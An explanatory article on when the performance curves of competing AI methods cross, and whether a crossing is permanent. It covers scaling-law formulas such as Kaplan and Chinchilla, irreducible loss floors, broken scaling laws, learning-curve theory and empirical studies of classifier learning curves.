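# Whether performance curves of competing AI methods cross permanently

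## What it means for one method's curve to cross another's

One AI method often performs better than another on a small budget but worse on a large one. When performance is plotted against budget, the two methods' curves cross at the budget where they perform equally well, called the *crossing point*. Researchers mostly test new ideas on small budgets, while companies build their leading systems on large ones, so it matters whether the curves will cross at a larger budget and whether they will later cross back. A *permanent crossing* is one after which the curves never cross again, though people mean at least three different things by that.

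*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of enlarging a small vision transformer, a type of neural network that classifies images. Some versions got wider layers and others got more layers. Among networks using the same number of arithmetic operations, the wider ones were more accurate when that number was low and the deeper ones when it was high, so someone who had tested only the small networks would have picked the wrong design to scale up.

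Pattern-recognition researchers have studied such crossings since the 1970s, sometimes under the name "scissor effect", as Viering and Loog recount in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021). The usual explanation, which Loog gives for classifiers in *Supervised Classification* (2017), is a tradeoff between the number of examples and the complexity of the method. A simple classifier has few quantities to estimate and can get them roughly right from a handful of examples, but it can't represent a complicated boundary however much data it has. A flexible classifier can represent the boundary but makes wild errors until it has seen enough data.

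### Terms

A *performance curve* plots how well a method does against the amount of some resource, such as training compute, data or search time. If the resource is the number of training examples, the plot is a *learning curve*. Viering and Loog define its value at n as the method's expected error on new examples after training on n examples, averaged over random training sets of that size. Without this averaging, one lucky training set can make two curves cross even if the averaged curves do not.

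*Loss* measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better. For language models, it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, gives the standard estimate for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. For every token, or piece of input, each parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, adds about four more operations per parameter. Compute for N parameters and T tokens is therefore C ≈ 6NT, so training a model with a billion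 parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Experiments that compare designs often use less compute. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for recording and checking research on language-model architectures, uses five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP.

Many performance curves roughly follow a *power law*, in which multiplying the resource by a fixed factor always divides the error by a fixed factor. The *exponent* sets how fast the error falls. Halving the error takes eight times the resource when the exponent is 1/3 and 64 times when it is 1/6. Viering and Loog cite a large study of translation, language, image and speech models whose exponents for data ran from 0.07 to 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data at the top of that range and about 20,000 times as much at the bottom.

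The *floor*, or irreducible loss, is the error that remains in a fitted curve however much of the resource one adds. The curve is L = E + A/C^γ, where E is the floor, γ the exponent and A a constant. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits this curve to training runs of roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP, with the exponent held at 1/6, and estimates the floor at 1.52. On that fit, a model with a loss of 2.52 is 1 above the floor, and 64 times the compute would halve only that excess, bringing the loss down to 2.02 rather than 1.26.

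A lower floor can decide which of two methods eventually wins, but a method's floor is hard to measure and is the last thing experiments reveal about it. The particle-physics guide includes an artificial problem whose true floor is 0.01. In the middle of the range, a plain power law with no floor fitted the results, and the curve had no bend to indicate that a floor existed. Only runs very close to the floor gave a good estimate, 0.0101.

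*Compute-equivalent gain* measures a new method's advantage in terms of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it as C′/C, where C is the compute used for the improved model and C′ is the compute the old method would need to match it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets the gain vary with compute, and an improvement whose gain does so is a *scale-dependent improvement*. For example, the paper estimates that transformers had a gain of 7.9 over LSTMs, an older type of network, at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one. The gain is 1 where the two methods' curves cross, and the crossing is permanent if the gain then rises above 1 and never falls below it again.

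### One training run is not a performance curve

Two training runs of the same method can produce progress graphs that cross, so a crossing between graphs is not necessarily a crossing between methods. Dehghani and colleagues reproduce a case in which the same image network was trained on a short schedule and on a long one. The short schedule lowered the learning rate (the size of each correction) early, which gave better accuracy at first and a clearly worse final result. The graphs cross even though only the settings differ. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) contains a similar pair of runs, one of which improves quickly and levels off, while the other starts slowly and passes it.

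A method's performance curve joins the end points of many runs, each with settings tuned for the budget at which it stops. *How to scale your HEP ML models* requires this tuning because the best learning rate and batch size both change as the budget grows. Tuning takes a lot of compute, so researchers cut back on it. One procedure in *ArchSpace* trains a single model per budget and reuses the settings that suit the older design. This is reasonable if the two designs are alike, but otherwise the newer design's curve understates its performance, and a real crossing may appear late or not at all.

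### The choice of axis

Whether two curves cross also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. If an operation costs the same under either method, converting operations into dollars only relabels the axis. But if one method costs twice as much per operation because it uses the hardware less efficiently, its curve shifts to the right by a factor of two relative to the other. The crossing point then moves, and it may fall outside the range that anyone can afford.

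For example, the curves of the wide and deep image networks cross when the axis is operations or parameters, but Dehghani and colleagues found that this pattern did not necessarily hold for running time. A wide network that looked clearly inferior to a 48-layer one of similar size was not necessarily worse once speed was taken into account. Layers have to run one after another, whereas the work inside a wide layer can run in parallel. In the particle-physics guide's measurements, deeper networks likewise took more chip time for the same theoretical compute.

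Parameter count is the most misleading measure for comparing methods. The Switch Transformer is a "mixture of experts", a network that holds many blocks and sends each input through only a few. It performs worse than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, but better than one with the same number of operations or the same running time. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of parameters at every layer, so it looks good per parameter but poor per operation. Parameter counts can mislead even within a single design. The image network ViT-Base has 86.5 million parameters if it cuts pictures into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and 95.3 million if the patches are 64 by 64, but the version with small patches performs about 84 times as many operations per picture.

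Even measurements of compute depend on conventions. Two influential studies of language models disagreed about how fast the best model size grows with compute, with one giving an exponent of 0.73 and the other 0.5. *How to scale your HEP ML models* lists several causes, including that the earlier study left some parameters out of its count. For predicting which method will lead in future, it makes sense to plot performance against whatever people budget, which is usually money or compute and sometimes data.

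On a single task, rescaling the vertical axis, for example by taking the logarithm of the loss, cannot change which method is ahead at a given budget, as long as better results still rank as better. Switching to a different measure, such as from loss to accuracy, is not a rescaling and can change which method is ahead.

Averaging over tasks can make two methods' curves cross even when they cross on no individual task. Suppose that on a small budget method A leads method B by 10 points on one task and trails by 4 on another, for an average lead of 3. On a large budget A leads by 2 and still trails by 4, for an average deficit of 1. The average curves cross, although A is ahead throughout on one task and B throughout on the other. Averaging can also hide crossings, for example when A loses its lead on one task but gains one on the other. Rescaling matters here too, because it changes how much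 each task counts towards the average.

### Three meanings of "permanent"

In the mathematical sense, a crossing is permanent if, as the resource grows without limit, one of two fixed methods stays ahead forever beyond some point. If their floors differ, even by a thousandth of a unit of loss, the method with the lower floor must eventually win, though this may take an extremely large amount of the resource. The question has a clear answer once the curves are specified, but experiments cannot settle it, for the reason given above about floors.

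In a more practical sense, a crossing is permanent if the two methods, kept fixed, do not cross again at any scale someone will reach. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, budgets grow ten-thousandfold in about six and a half years, so a second reversal at ten thousand times today's budgets would be a real concern, while one at 10³⁰ times would not, even if it were mathematically certain. Evidence for this kind of permanence comes from extrapolations that have been checked. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a method that adds parameters during language model training has a better fitted exponent than the standard method, so its advantage should widen with scale. The fits used runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and accurately predicted the result of a test run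 with eight times the compute of the largest. This is encouraging for extrapolation by a factor of eight, but the largest commercial models use more than ten thousand times as much compute as that test run.

Most people who argue about the future of AI are comparing two families of methods that researchers keep improving, rather than two fixed methods. Whether one family overtakes the other depends on research effort as well as on the shape of two curves. Gundlach and colleagues chose an LSTM that reflects good practice from before transformers and left out later variants such as xLSTM. The widening gap they found is therefore evidence about those fixed methods, and hardly any evidence about what the LSTM's relatives might have achieved with a decade of equal effort. Effort is seldom equal, and one family's lead may last partly because researchers have stopped working on the other. Dehghani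 and colleagues worry that methods which seem to train faster attract more users, who then optimise them further, so that a field can get stuck with an option that is good but not the best.

A method can stay ahead of one rival and still be overtaken by another, as speech recognition shows. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models that did far more computation and relied less on such knowledge. The statistical methods won, and in Sutton's account the older approach never recovered, so the crossing between those two has lasted. But a forecast that hidden Markov models would lead speech recognition once computers grew large enough would have failed, because deep learning later produced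 dramatically better systems.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error, and his short essay makes the best-known informal case that crossings last. He starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available were constant, in which case the way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. Sutton argues that this always helps in the short term but later plateaus and even hinders further progress, and that the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning. His examples come from chess, Go, speech and computer vision.

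The knowledge-based method starts with lower error but flattens early, while the general method starts with higher error and keeps improving. As computation gets cheaper, everyone uses more of it, so the curves cross within a few years. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* treats this as a familiar pattern in language processing as well, where "the curves cross" and the neural method eventually performs better.

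Sutton's essay contains no measured curves, and it takes its examples from contests that general methods had already won, so it cannot show how often a general method fails to catch up. Sutton also thinks that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but that researchers commit to one or the other, and that built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. These claims are about families of methods that are still being developed, so a plot of two fixed methods could not confirm or refute them.

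It also leaves open whether the general method that wins today will stay ahead of the next one. In the 1970s, hidden Markov models were the general method that relied on heavy computation, but by the time deep learning arrived, they were the method that relied more on human knowledge. The same could happen to large language models. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he said would be "another instance of the bitter lesson" in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He granted that language models exploit enormous computation, but pointed out that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because scaling on internet text worked very well but the internet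 is finite. He has a stake in the matter, since he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build the kind of learner he favours.

Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, in which case the later progress would continue the language model's curve rather than cross it. Sutton replied that people could always have started from human knowledge and added the scalable part later, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. They disagree partly about where one method ends and another begins, which can't be settled by plotting performance. Sutton also told Patel that his lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

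## How many times two curves can cross in theory

The number of times the performance curves of two fixed methods can cross depends on their shapes. Pure power laws can cross only once, so any crossing is permanent. Adding floors to the power laws allows a second crossing, and curves that bend or rise can cross any number of times.

### Two pure power laws

Suppose that on a budget of x one method has an error of a₁·x^(−b₁) and another has an error of a₂·x^(−b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the exponents. If the exponents differ, the errors are equal at exactly one budget:

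x = (a₁/a₂)^(1/(b₁ − b₂))

On a plot with logarithmic axes, each curve is a straight line, and two lines that aren't parallel meet once. The method with the larger exponent has the steeper line, so it leads at every budget beyond the crossing point. If the exponents are equal, the lines are parallel and never meet, and the better method keeps the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale.

The formula determines the number of crossings but can't reliably locate the crossing, because it divides by the difference between two exponents, which is often tiny. If one method has 1.5 times the error of the other at some starting budget, but its exponent is larger by 0.02, it catches up at 10^8.8 (about 640 million) times that budget. If its exponent is larger by only 0.01, it catches up at 10^17.6 times the starting budget. If training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the first crossing would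 come after about 14 years and the second after about 29. Mistakes in the starting ratio matter less, but with an exponent gap of 0.02, a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.5 still moves the crossing to a budget 25 times larger.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that two of their own fits would eventually cross. One predicted a language model's loss from its training compute, with an exponent of 0.050. The other predicted the lowest loss that the training data would allow. Efficient training needs only slowly growing amounts of data as compute increases, so this limit fell with an exponent of only about 0.03. Beyond the crossing, the predicted loss would be below the limit, which is impossible, so the fits must fail at or before that point. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the fits would cross at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but warned that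 slightly different exponents could move the crossing roughly tenfold in either direction.

### Curves with floors

If the two methods have floors E₁ and E₂, the gap between their curves is

(E₁ − E₂) + a₁·x^(−b₁) − a₂·x^(−b₂)

and the curves cross wherever the gap changes sign. This can happen at most twice. The floors are constants, so they have no effect on the slope of the gap, and the two power laws have equal slopes at only one budget. The gap therefore has a single turning point, and a curve with one turning point can pass through zero no more than twice.

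Descartes' rule of signs gives the same limit and also distinguishes cases by the signs of the terms. The rule was originally for polynomials, but Laguerre extended it to exponents that aren't whole numbers. *Some remarks about Descartes' rule of signs* (Albouy and Fu, 2013) gives a short proof. When the terms are in order of their exponents, the number of crossings is at most the number of times the sign changes from one term to the next. If there are fewer crossings than sign changes, the difference is an even number (a point where the curves touch without crossing counts as two crossings).

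Let method 1 have the larger exponent. If its floor is no higher than method 2's, the signs change once, so the curves cross exactly once and method 1 leads from then on. If its floor is higher, the signs change twice, so there are two crossings or none. Method 2 then leads at both ends, and method 1 can lead only temporarily, between the crossings.

For example, let A's error be 2 + 8x^(−1/2) and B's be 1 + 6x^(−1/4). A improves faster but has the higher floor. If u = x^(−1/4), the two errors are equal when 8u² − 6u + 1 = 0, which gives u = 1/2 or u = 1/4. The curves meet at x = 16, where both errors are 4, and again at x = 256, where both are 2.5. B has the lower error below 16, A has it from 16 to 256, and B has it at every x above 256.

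At x = 50, A's lead is at its widest, about 0.125, and its curve is still the steeper of the two on logarithmic axes. Extending both curves as straight lines on those axes would make the lead grow, so someone who stopped measuring there would have good reason to think that A would stay ahead.

Changing only A's floor produces every possible outcome. With a floor of 1 or less, A overtakes B once and stays ahead. With a floor between 1 and 2.125, the curves cross twice, and above 2.125 they never cross. If the floor is 1.01, A takes the lead at about x = 3.2 and keeps it until about x = 1.3 × 10¹¹. For anyone whose budget can't reach the second crossing, the first is permanent in practice, though not mathematically. Small experiments provide little information about floors, so their results often won't be enough to distinguish these cases.

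Albouy and Fu prove that when the signs of the terms allow two crossings, one can choose the sizes of the terms to put the crossings at any two budgets, whatever the exponents. One crossing may fall at a budget too small for the formula to apply, because a power law grows without limit as the budget shrinks, whereas a real classifier's error doesn't normally get much worse than guessing. An experimenter may therefore see one crossing where the fitted formulas have two.

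### Two formulas that agree where they were measured

The two best-known formulas for language model loss show that a good fit over the measured range is weak evidence of what happens beyond it. Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws. In their formula, a model trained with the best use of its compute C has loss L = (C₀/C)^0.050, where C₀ is about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They knew the formula would eventually fail, because natural language is partly unpredictable and the loss has to level off above zero.

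Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included a floor. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. People usually call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the same group trained. It seems to have two power laws, but when compute is split between N and D in the best way, both terms shrink at the same rate. As a function of compute the loss is then a floor plus one power law, approximately 1.69 + 1071/C^0.1535.

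So the Chinchilla curve has the larger exponent and the higher floor, and by the rule of signs it must meet Kaplan's curve twice or not at all. The two formulas give the following losses.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan formula | Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.32 | 3.54 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.64 | 2.60 |
| 10²² | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.05 | 1.74 |

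The curves cross near 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and again near 3 × 10²¹. Their losses differ by at most 0.05 from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, but by almost 0.5 at 10²⁶. Both curves describe roughly the same method, and the groups used different text and counted compute differently, so neither crossing is evidence that one kind of model beats another. But if two rival methods had produced these curves, the one with the lower loss at 10²¹ FLOP would have had the higher loss at 10²⁶.

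A curve with a floor can also look like a pure power law with a different exponent, which helps explain why the two groups disagreed about how fast the best model size grows with compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs at the small model sizes in Kaplan's study, counted parameters as Kaplan had, and got roughly Kaplan's exponent for that growth.

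The limit of two crossings applies to real methods only as far as the Chinchilla formula describes them, and that formula is also imperfect. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that straight-line fits to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results gave different predictions, and left this curvature for later work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further the predicted runs were in compute from the fitted ones. *Skaling* (2026) combines the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas. On one large set of runs, the combination had about half the Chinchilla formula's error inside the fitted range (0.41 against 0.77), but nearly the same error at the farthest extrapolation (2.32 against 2.46). When fitted to an L-shaped selection of the runs, it did far better than Chinchilla at that distance, so the choice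 of runs matters as well as the choice of formula. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a floor plus a power law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, which seems right.

### Curves with breaks

Some performance curves change slope partway. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe them with a formula borrowed from astrophysics. With one break it is

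y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

The constant a is the floor and d is the budget at which the break happens. Far below d, the last bracket is close to 1, so the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. If c₁ is negative, progress slows after the break, and if c₀ + c₁ is also negative, the error rises. Each further break adds another bracket.

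One break can reverse a crossing even when neither method has a floor. Suppose A's error is x^(−0.2) throughout, and B's error is 2x^(−0.3) up to a budget of one million, where its exponent drops sharply to 0.1. B overtakes A at x = 1,024 and has about half of A's error at the break. A retakes the lead at about x = 980 million. Even very precise results from budgets below one million would not reveal this second crossing. If B's exponent later rose again, there could be a third.

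If the breaks are sharp and there are no floors, two curves with m and n breaks can cross up to m + n + 1 times, because the gap between them on logarithmic axes consists of that many straight pieces and each piece can pass through zero once. A formula with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve, so there is no limit on the number of crossings if the number of breaks is unlimited.

How much this matters depends on how many breaks real curves have. Caballero and colleagues found that a few were usually enough. On a benchmark of results at different scales, their formula gave the best extrapolation for 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while a floor plus a single power law was best for 4% and 5%. Many of these results were error rates on tasks that the network had not been trained for directly. A network's loss on its own training material usually follows a power law more closely.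 Extra crossings are therefore a bigger concern for comparisons based on scores on particular tasks.

A better formula can't reveal a break that lies far beyond the data. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several quantities at once, such as model size, data and learning rate. In one test, a network must discover which 4 of 40 bits determine the answer. Networks show no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, yet the formula accurately extrapolated the later improvement. The paper also simulates the task without noise, as if results were averaged over infinitely many runs. Even then, extrapolating past a break worked only when some of the fitted points were close enough to the break.

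### Methods that get worse with more data

A method's average error sometimes rises as it sees more examples. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects the known cases. As a simple example, suppose a learner has to estimate a coin's chance of heads and starts out treating every value as equally likely. Before the first toss it predicts 50%, which is right for a fair coin. After one toss it predicts 67% for whichever side came up, and its expected loss rises from 0.69 to 0.75. More tosses bring the loss back down. A method that ignored the data and always predicted 50% would have a lower expected loss from the first toss onwards, but only because the coin is fair.

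A more common pattern is *peaking*, in which the error rises and then falls again. Researchers first observed it in 1989 in a linear classifier, whose error peaks when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of measurements describing each example. The classifier is least stable there because it has just enough data to fit everything, including the noise. If a rival's error falls steadily through the same range, the two curves can cross on the way up the peak and again on the way down. Older scaling formulas can't represent a peak because none of them can both rise and fall. Penalising extreme settings (*regularisation*) can often remove the peak if the penalty is tuned carefully. In that case, the extra crossings came from poor tuning rather than the method itself.

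*Dipping* is worse, because the error rises and never recovers, even with infinite data. It requires that no rule available to the learner is fully correct and that the learner optimises something other than the measure used to judge it. The second condition is very common, because error rates are hard to optimise directly and most classifiers minimise a smoother substitute. In an extreme constructed case, every linear classifier trained on a substitute of the usual kind ends up with an error rate close to 100%. A method that dips can overtake a rival and then fall behind it permanently, even if the task stays the same.

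Some methods get worse at certain numbers of examples even when they minimise exactly the loss on which they are judged, and one of them has a learning curve that goes up and down forever. A smooth curve running through the middle of those swings would cross it infinitely often, so there would be no last crossing.

Most of these examples are artificial, and many practitioners dismiss them for that reason. Loog and Viering reply that nobody has shown that such behaviour does not occur in real problems, though they report that peaking seems uncommon in a large database of learning curves. One way to prevent such behaviour is to keep the old model until a new one, trained on more data, does significantly better on held-out examples. For classification, mathematicians have proved that a learner can improve steadily and still reach the best possible error on every problem.

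### What learning theory can promise

Some results in learning theory predict a crossing from how two methods work, without fitting any curves. The best known comes from Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan, who compared two simple classifiers in 2001. *Naive Bayes* treats each feature separately. To recognise spam, for example, it estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, then combines these estimates as if the words were independent. *Logistic regression* adjusts the weights of all the words together to predict the label. Both methods classify with a weighted sum of the features, but they set the weights differently.

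Ng and Jordan argued that naive Bayes has higher error than logistic regression in the limit, because it assumes that words are independent and they are not, but that it gets near its limit with far fewer examples. With d features, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of d, since it makes d separate estimates and each is easy. Logistic regression may need a number proportional to d. Naive Bayes should therefore do better on small datasets and logistic regression on large ones. Viering and Loog report that the curves crossed on 7 of the 15 datasets in Ng and Jordan's experiments.

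The argument gives a reason to expect a crossing but doesn't guarantee one. If the features are independent given the label, both methods approach the same error, and naive Bayes may never lose its lead. The number of examples given for logistic regression is a worst case, so on an easier problem it may be ahead almost from the start. Even with unlimited data, logistic regression can make more errors than naive Bayes if no weighted sum fits the data well, because it minimises a substitute for the error rate. In a 2008 comment on the paper, Jing-Hao Xue and Michael Titterington reported experiments and simulations in which the two regimes did not appear reliably. They also objected to generalising from this one pair to all methods of the two types. The argument is strongest as an explanation of crossings that people have already observed.

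*No-free-lunch theorems* apply to all learning methods. In a simple version, there is a finite set of inputs, each labelled yes or no, and every possible labelling is equally likely. The labels a method has seen then carry no information about the rest, so its average accuracy on new inputs stays at one half however many labels it sees. Any two methods therefore have the same flat curve when averaged over all labellings, and a method that leads on some must trail on others. Real tasks have patterns, such as similar pictures usually showing similar things, so some methods can still be better than others in practice. But the theorem means that no method can lead on every possible task, so a proof that one method's lead is permanent has to assume something about the tasks.

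Some methods approach the best possible error on every problem as the data grow, but Luc Devroye showed that no number of examples is enough to guarantee that such a method has overtaken its weaker rivals. For any learner, take any sequence of error rates that starts at no more than 1/16 and shrinks to zero, however slowly. There is a problem with a perfect solution on which the learner's average error is at least as high as the corresponding rate in the sequence at every number of examples.

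The slow problem in this theorem is built to defeat a particular learner, and restricting the possible answers can exclude that problem. Viering and Loog describe a 2021 result by Olivier Bousquet and colleagues for problems in which some rule in a known set is exactly right. The best achievable learning curve has one of only three shapes, depending on the set: it falls exponentially, follows a power law or can be arbitrarily slow. Where the set allows exponential learning, a method that achieves it will eventually beat any method that follows a power law. For a task such as predicting text, nobody knows a set of rules that is sure to contain the right one, so the 2021 result can't be used to determine which shape applies.

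## Learning curves measured on many datasets

The best-known count of crossings comes from *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003), which compared logistic regression, the weighted-sum method described above, with the more flexible decision tree on tasks with two possible classes. A decision tree classifies each case with a series of tests, such as whether a person's income is above some value, and each result determines the next test. The two learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Viering and Loog's review cites this count as perhaps the most convincing evidence that learning curves cross.

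### Decision trees and logistic regression

All 36 datasets came from real applications, and their largest training sets ranged from 320 examples to 1.2 million. At each training set size, Perlich and colleagues drew ten random training sets, trained both methods on the same examples and averaged the results. They measured accuracy and ranking quality, which is the chance that a random member of a class gets a higher score for that class than a random non-member. They counted one method as better only if each method's average lay outside the other's error bars. The table groups the datasets by what happened as the training set grew.

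| Result | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Trees moved ahead | 11 |
| Logistic regression moved ahead | 4 |
| Trees led throughout | 9 |
| Logistic regression led throughout | 5 |
| No clear winner at the largest size | 6 |
| Different results for accuracy and ranking | 1 |

The count of 15 may include pairs that started level rather than in the opposite order, because a method counted as having "moved ahead" if it was no better on small training sets and better on large ones. Some of the 14 datasets with one leader throughout may also have crossings below the measured range. The smallest training sets already had about five examples for every quantity that logistic regression had to estimate, and Perlich and colleagues point out that starting with larger sets makes trees more likely to lead from the beginning.

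The datasets differed in how separable the two classes were. Perlich and colleagues estimated separability by the best ranking score that any of their methods achieved, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Three datasets were so easy that all the methods quickly became nearly perfect. On the others with a score of at least 0.85, trees were more accurate at the largest training size in all but two cases. On three of the 13 datasets with scores of 0.8 or less, the methods were indistinguishable. On the other ten, logistic regression was more accurate on six, trees were more accurate on two, and two were ties. Perlich and colleagues attribute this pattern to the way a tree searches through many possible questions. When the classes are easy to separate, they argue, the search finds real structure that a weighted sum would miss, but in noisy data it fits the noise.

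Separability is less useful for predicting a crossing than these results suggest, because its estimate depends on the amount of data. The trees' ranking scores were still rising at the largest size on almost every dataset, so the true separability was probably higher than the estimate. The two low-separability datasets on which trees won may be examples. One of them, a set of patent records, was by far the largest in the study, and trees overtook logistic regression on it only after more than 100,000 examples. An experimenter with 50,000 patents would have chosen logistic regression, with no sign from the results at that size that trees would do better on the full dataset.

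To show how much a benchmark's result depends on training-set size, Perlich and colleagues worked out what would have happened if someone had picked the size for each of the 36 datasets to favour one method. With sizes that favoured trees, trees won on accuracy on 22 datasets, lost on one and tied on 13. With sizes that favoured logistic regression, trees won on 8, lost on 14 and tied on 14. An earlier comparison of 33 methods by Lim, Loh and Shih (2000) had found that logistic regression made fewer errors on average than the same tree program, but its training sets averaged 900 examples, compared with 60,000 at the largest sizes in the 2003 study.

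The crossing point also depends on the measure. On a dataset of census records, trees became more accurate than logistic regression at around 10,000 examples but still ranked people less well at 40,000. In general, when trees overtook logistic regression, they needed no more examples to do so on accuracy than on ranking.

The shapes of the curves give some evidence about whether these crossings last. Logistic regression had levelled off or was clearly levelling off on virtually every dataset, while the trees mostly kept improving. A second reversal therefore looks unlikely where trees had taken the lead. The four crossings where logistic regression overtook trees are less certain to last, because a tree that is still improving could catch up again. Given enough data, trees can approximate any boundary that logistic regression can draw, so they should at least come close to matching its performance.

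Combining the methods can also make it unnecessary to choose between them. On Californian housing data, Perlich and colleagues gave the decision tree the output of logistic regression as an extra feature. The hybrid matched logistic regression on small training sets and the tree on large ones, and did substantially better than both near the crossing point.

### Studies that found few crossings or none

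Viering and Loog name two papers with contrary evidence. In the first, from 1996, Ron Kohavi compared decision trees with naive Bayes on nine datasets. On eight of them, one method led at every size, and he concluded that in most cases the curves would not cross even with much more data. Perlich and colleagues set out partly to test this claim. Their patent example gives reason to doubt it, because the curves crossed at a size larger than most public datasets of the 1990s. But they used logistic regression instead of naive Bayes, so their results don't refute the claim for Kohavi's pair of methods.

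In the second paper, *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020), Bornschein and colleagues compared neural networks with one another on image datasets. They found that comparing networks on small subsets of the data could be a reliable way to choose between them, which would not work if the curves often crossed. Viering and Loog treat this as a claim about deep learning in particular, with possible exceptions that nobody yet understands.

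The large study mentioned earlier, which measured exponents for translation, language, image and speech models, provides some support for this. The exponents depended mostly on the kind of task. Changing the network's design or the training algorithm mainly multiplied the error by a constant, and curves that differ only by a constant factor never cross. Viering and Loog caution that the study did not test power laws against other formulas, and even a tiny difference in exponents can make curves cross at a very large amount of training data.

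These results are compatible with frequent crossings between simple and flexible methods, because all of Bornschein's networks were flexible. None had a simple method's advantage on small datasets or its early plateau. The number of crossings a study finds therefore depends partly on how different its chosen methods are.

Another common type of evidence compares results on small and large datasets instead of varying the size of each dataset. Viering and Loog cite a study of 294 datasets by Strang and colleagues, which found that nonlinear methods do better when datasets are large. This agrees with the pattern in Perlich's results but doesn't show that any curves crossed, since large datasets may differ from small ones in other ways, such as the number of features.

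### Databases of learning curves

Two larger collections let us compare many methods at once. *LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023) measured 20 classification methods on 246 datasets, although some curves are missing and the paper on the later version counts only 196 datasets. Training sets started at 16 examples and grew by a factor of about 1.4 at each step, with 25 random splits per dataset. Every method used its default settings.

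For each pair of methods, Mohr and colleagues calculated how often one was behind at 16 examples but finished ahead. Gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, was likely to overtake methods that started ahead of it. So were random forests, which average many trees. The perceptron, a simple linear method, almost never overtook a method that started ahead of it, and other methods often overtook it when it started ahead. The order at 16 examples therefore predicted the final order well for some pairs and poorly for others.

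This calculation can't reveal repeated crossings. If a method starts behind and finishes ahead, the curves must have crossed an odd number of times, perhaps once or three times. If they crossed twice, the final order is the same as the first, so the pair looks as if it never crossed.

Its 2025 successor, *LCDB 1.1* by Yan, Mohr and Viering, has better data on this question. It measured 32 methods on 265 datasets, with training sets growing by only about 9% per step, and took 800,000 hours of processor time. It added CatBoost, a popular version of gradient boosting, and three recent neural methods. Yan and colleagues report the probability that the curves of a given pair of methods cross. They also tested how much crossings matter for choosing a method with *successive halving*, which trains all the candidates on a little data, drops the worst, and gives the survivors more. The procedure almost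 always picked the best or second-best of five methods whose curves rarely crossed. It did so less often for five whose curves often crossed, because it sometimes dropped the eventual winner early.

How often two curves cross more than once is harder to establish than how often they change order. When the curves run close together, their measured averages can swap places by chance, so a simple count of swaps would be too high. A useful count would treat a lead as lost only if it had been statistically significant.

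Curve shapes give less direct evidence, since some shapes make repeated crossings likely. Loog and Viering described peaking as uncommon, based on the first database. But when Yan and colleagues took the denser measurements on 72 carefully chosen datasets, they found that 14.9% of curves were badly behaved, meaning that they got significantly worse somewhere or significantly broke the pattern of diminishing returns. By the same test, 8.1% of curves in the older database were badly behaved. Error rose somewhere in 9.9% of the new curves. About 5% had a peak, and 6.1% dipped, ending significantly worse than they had been at some smaller training set size.

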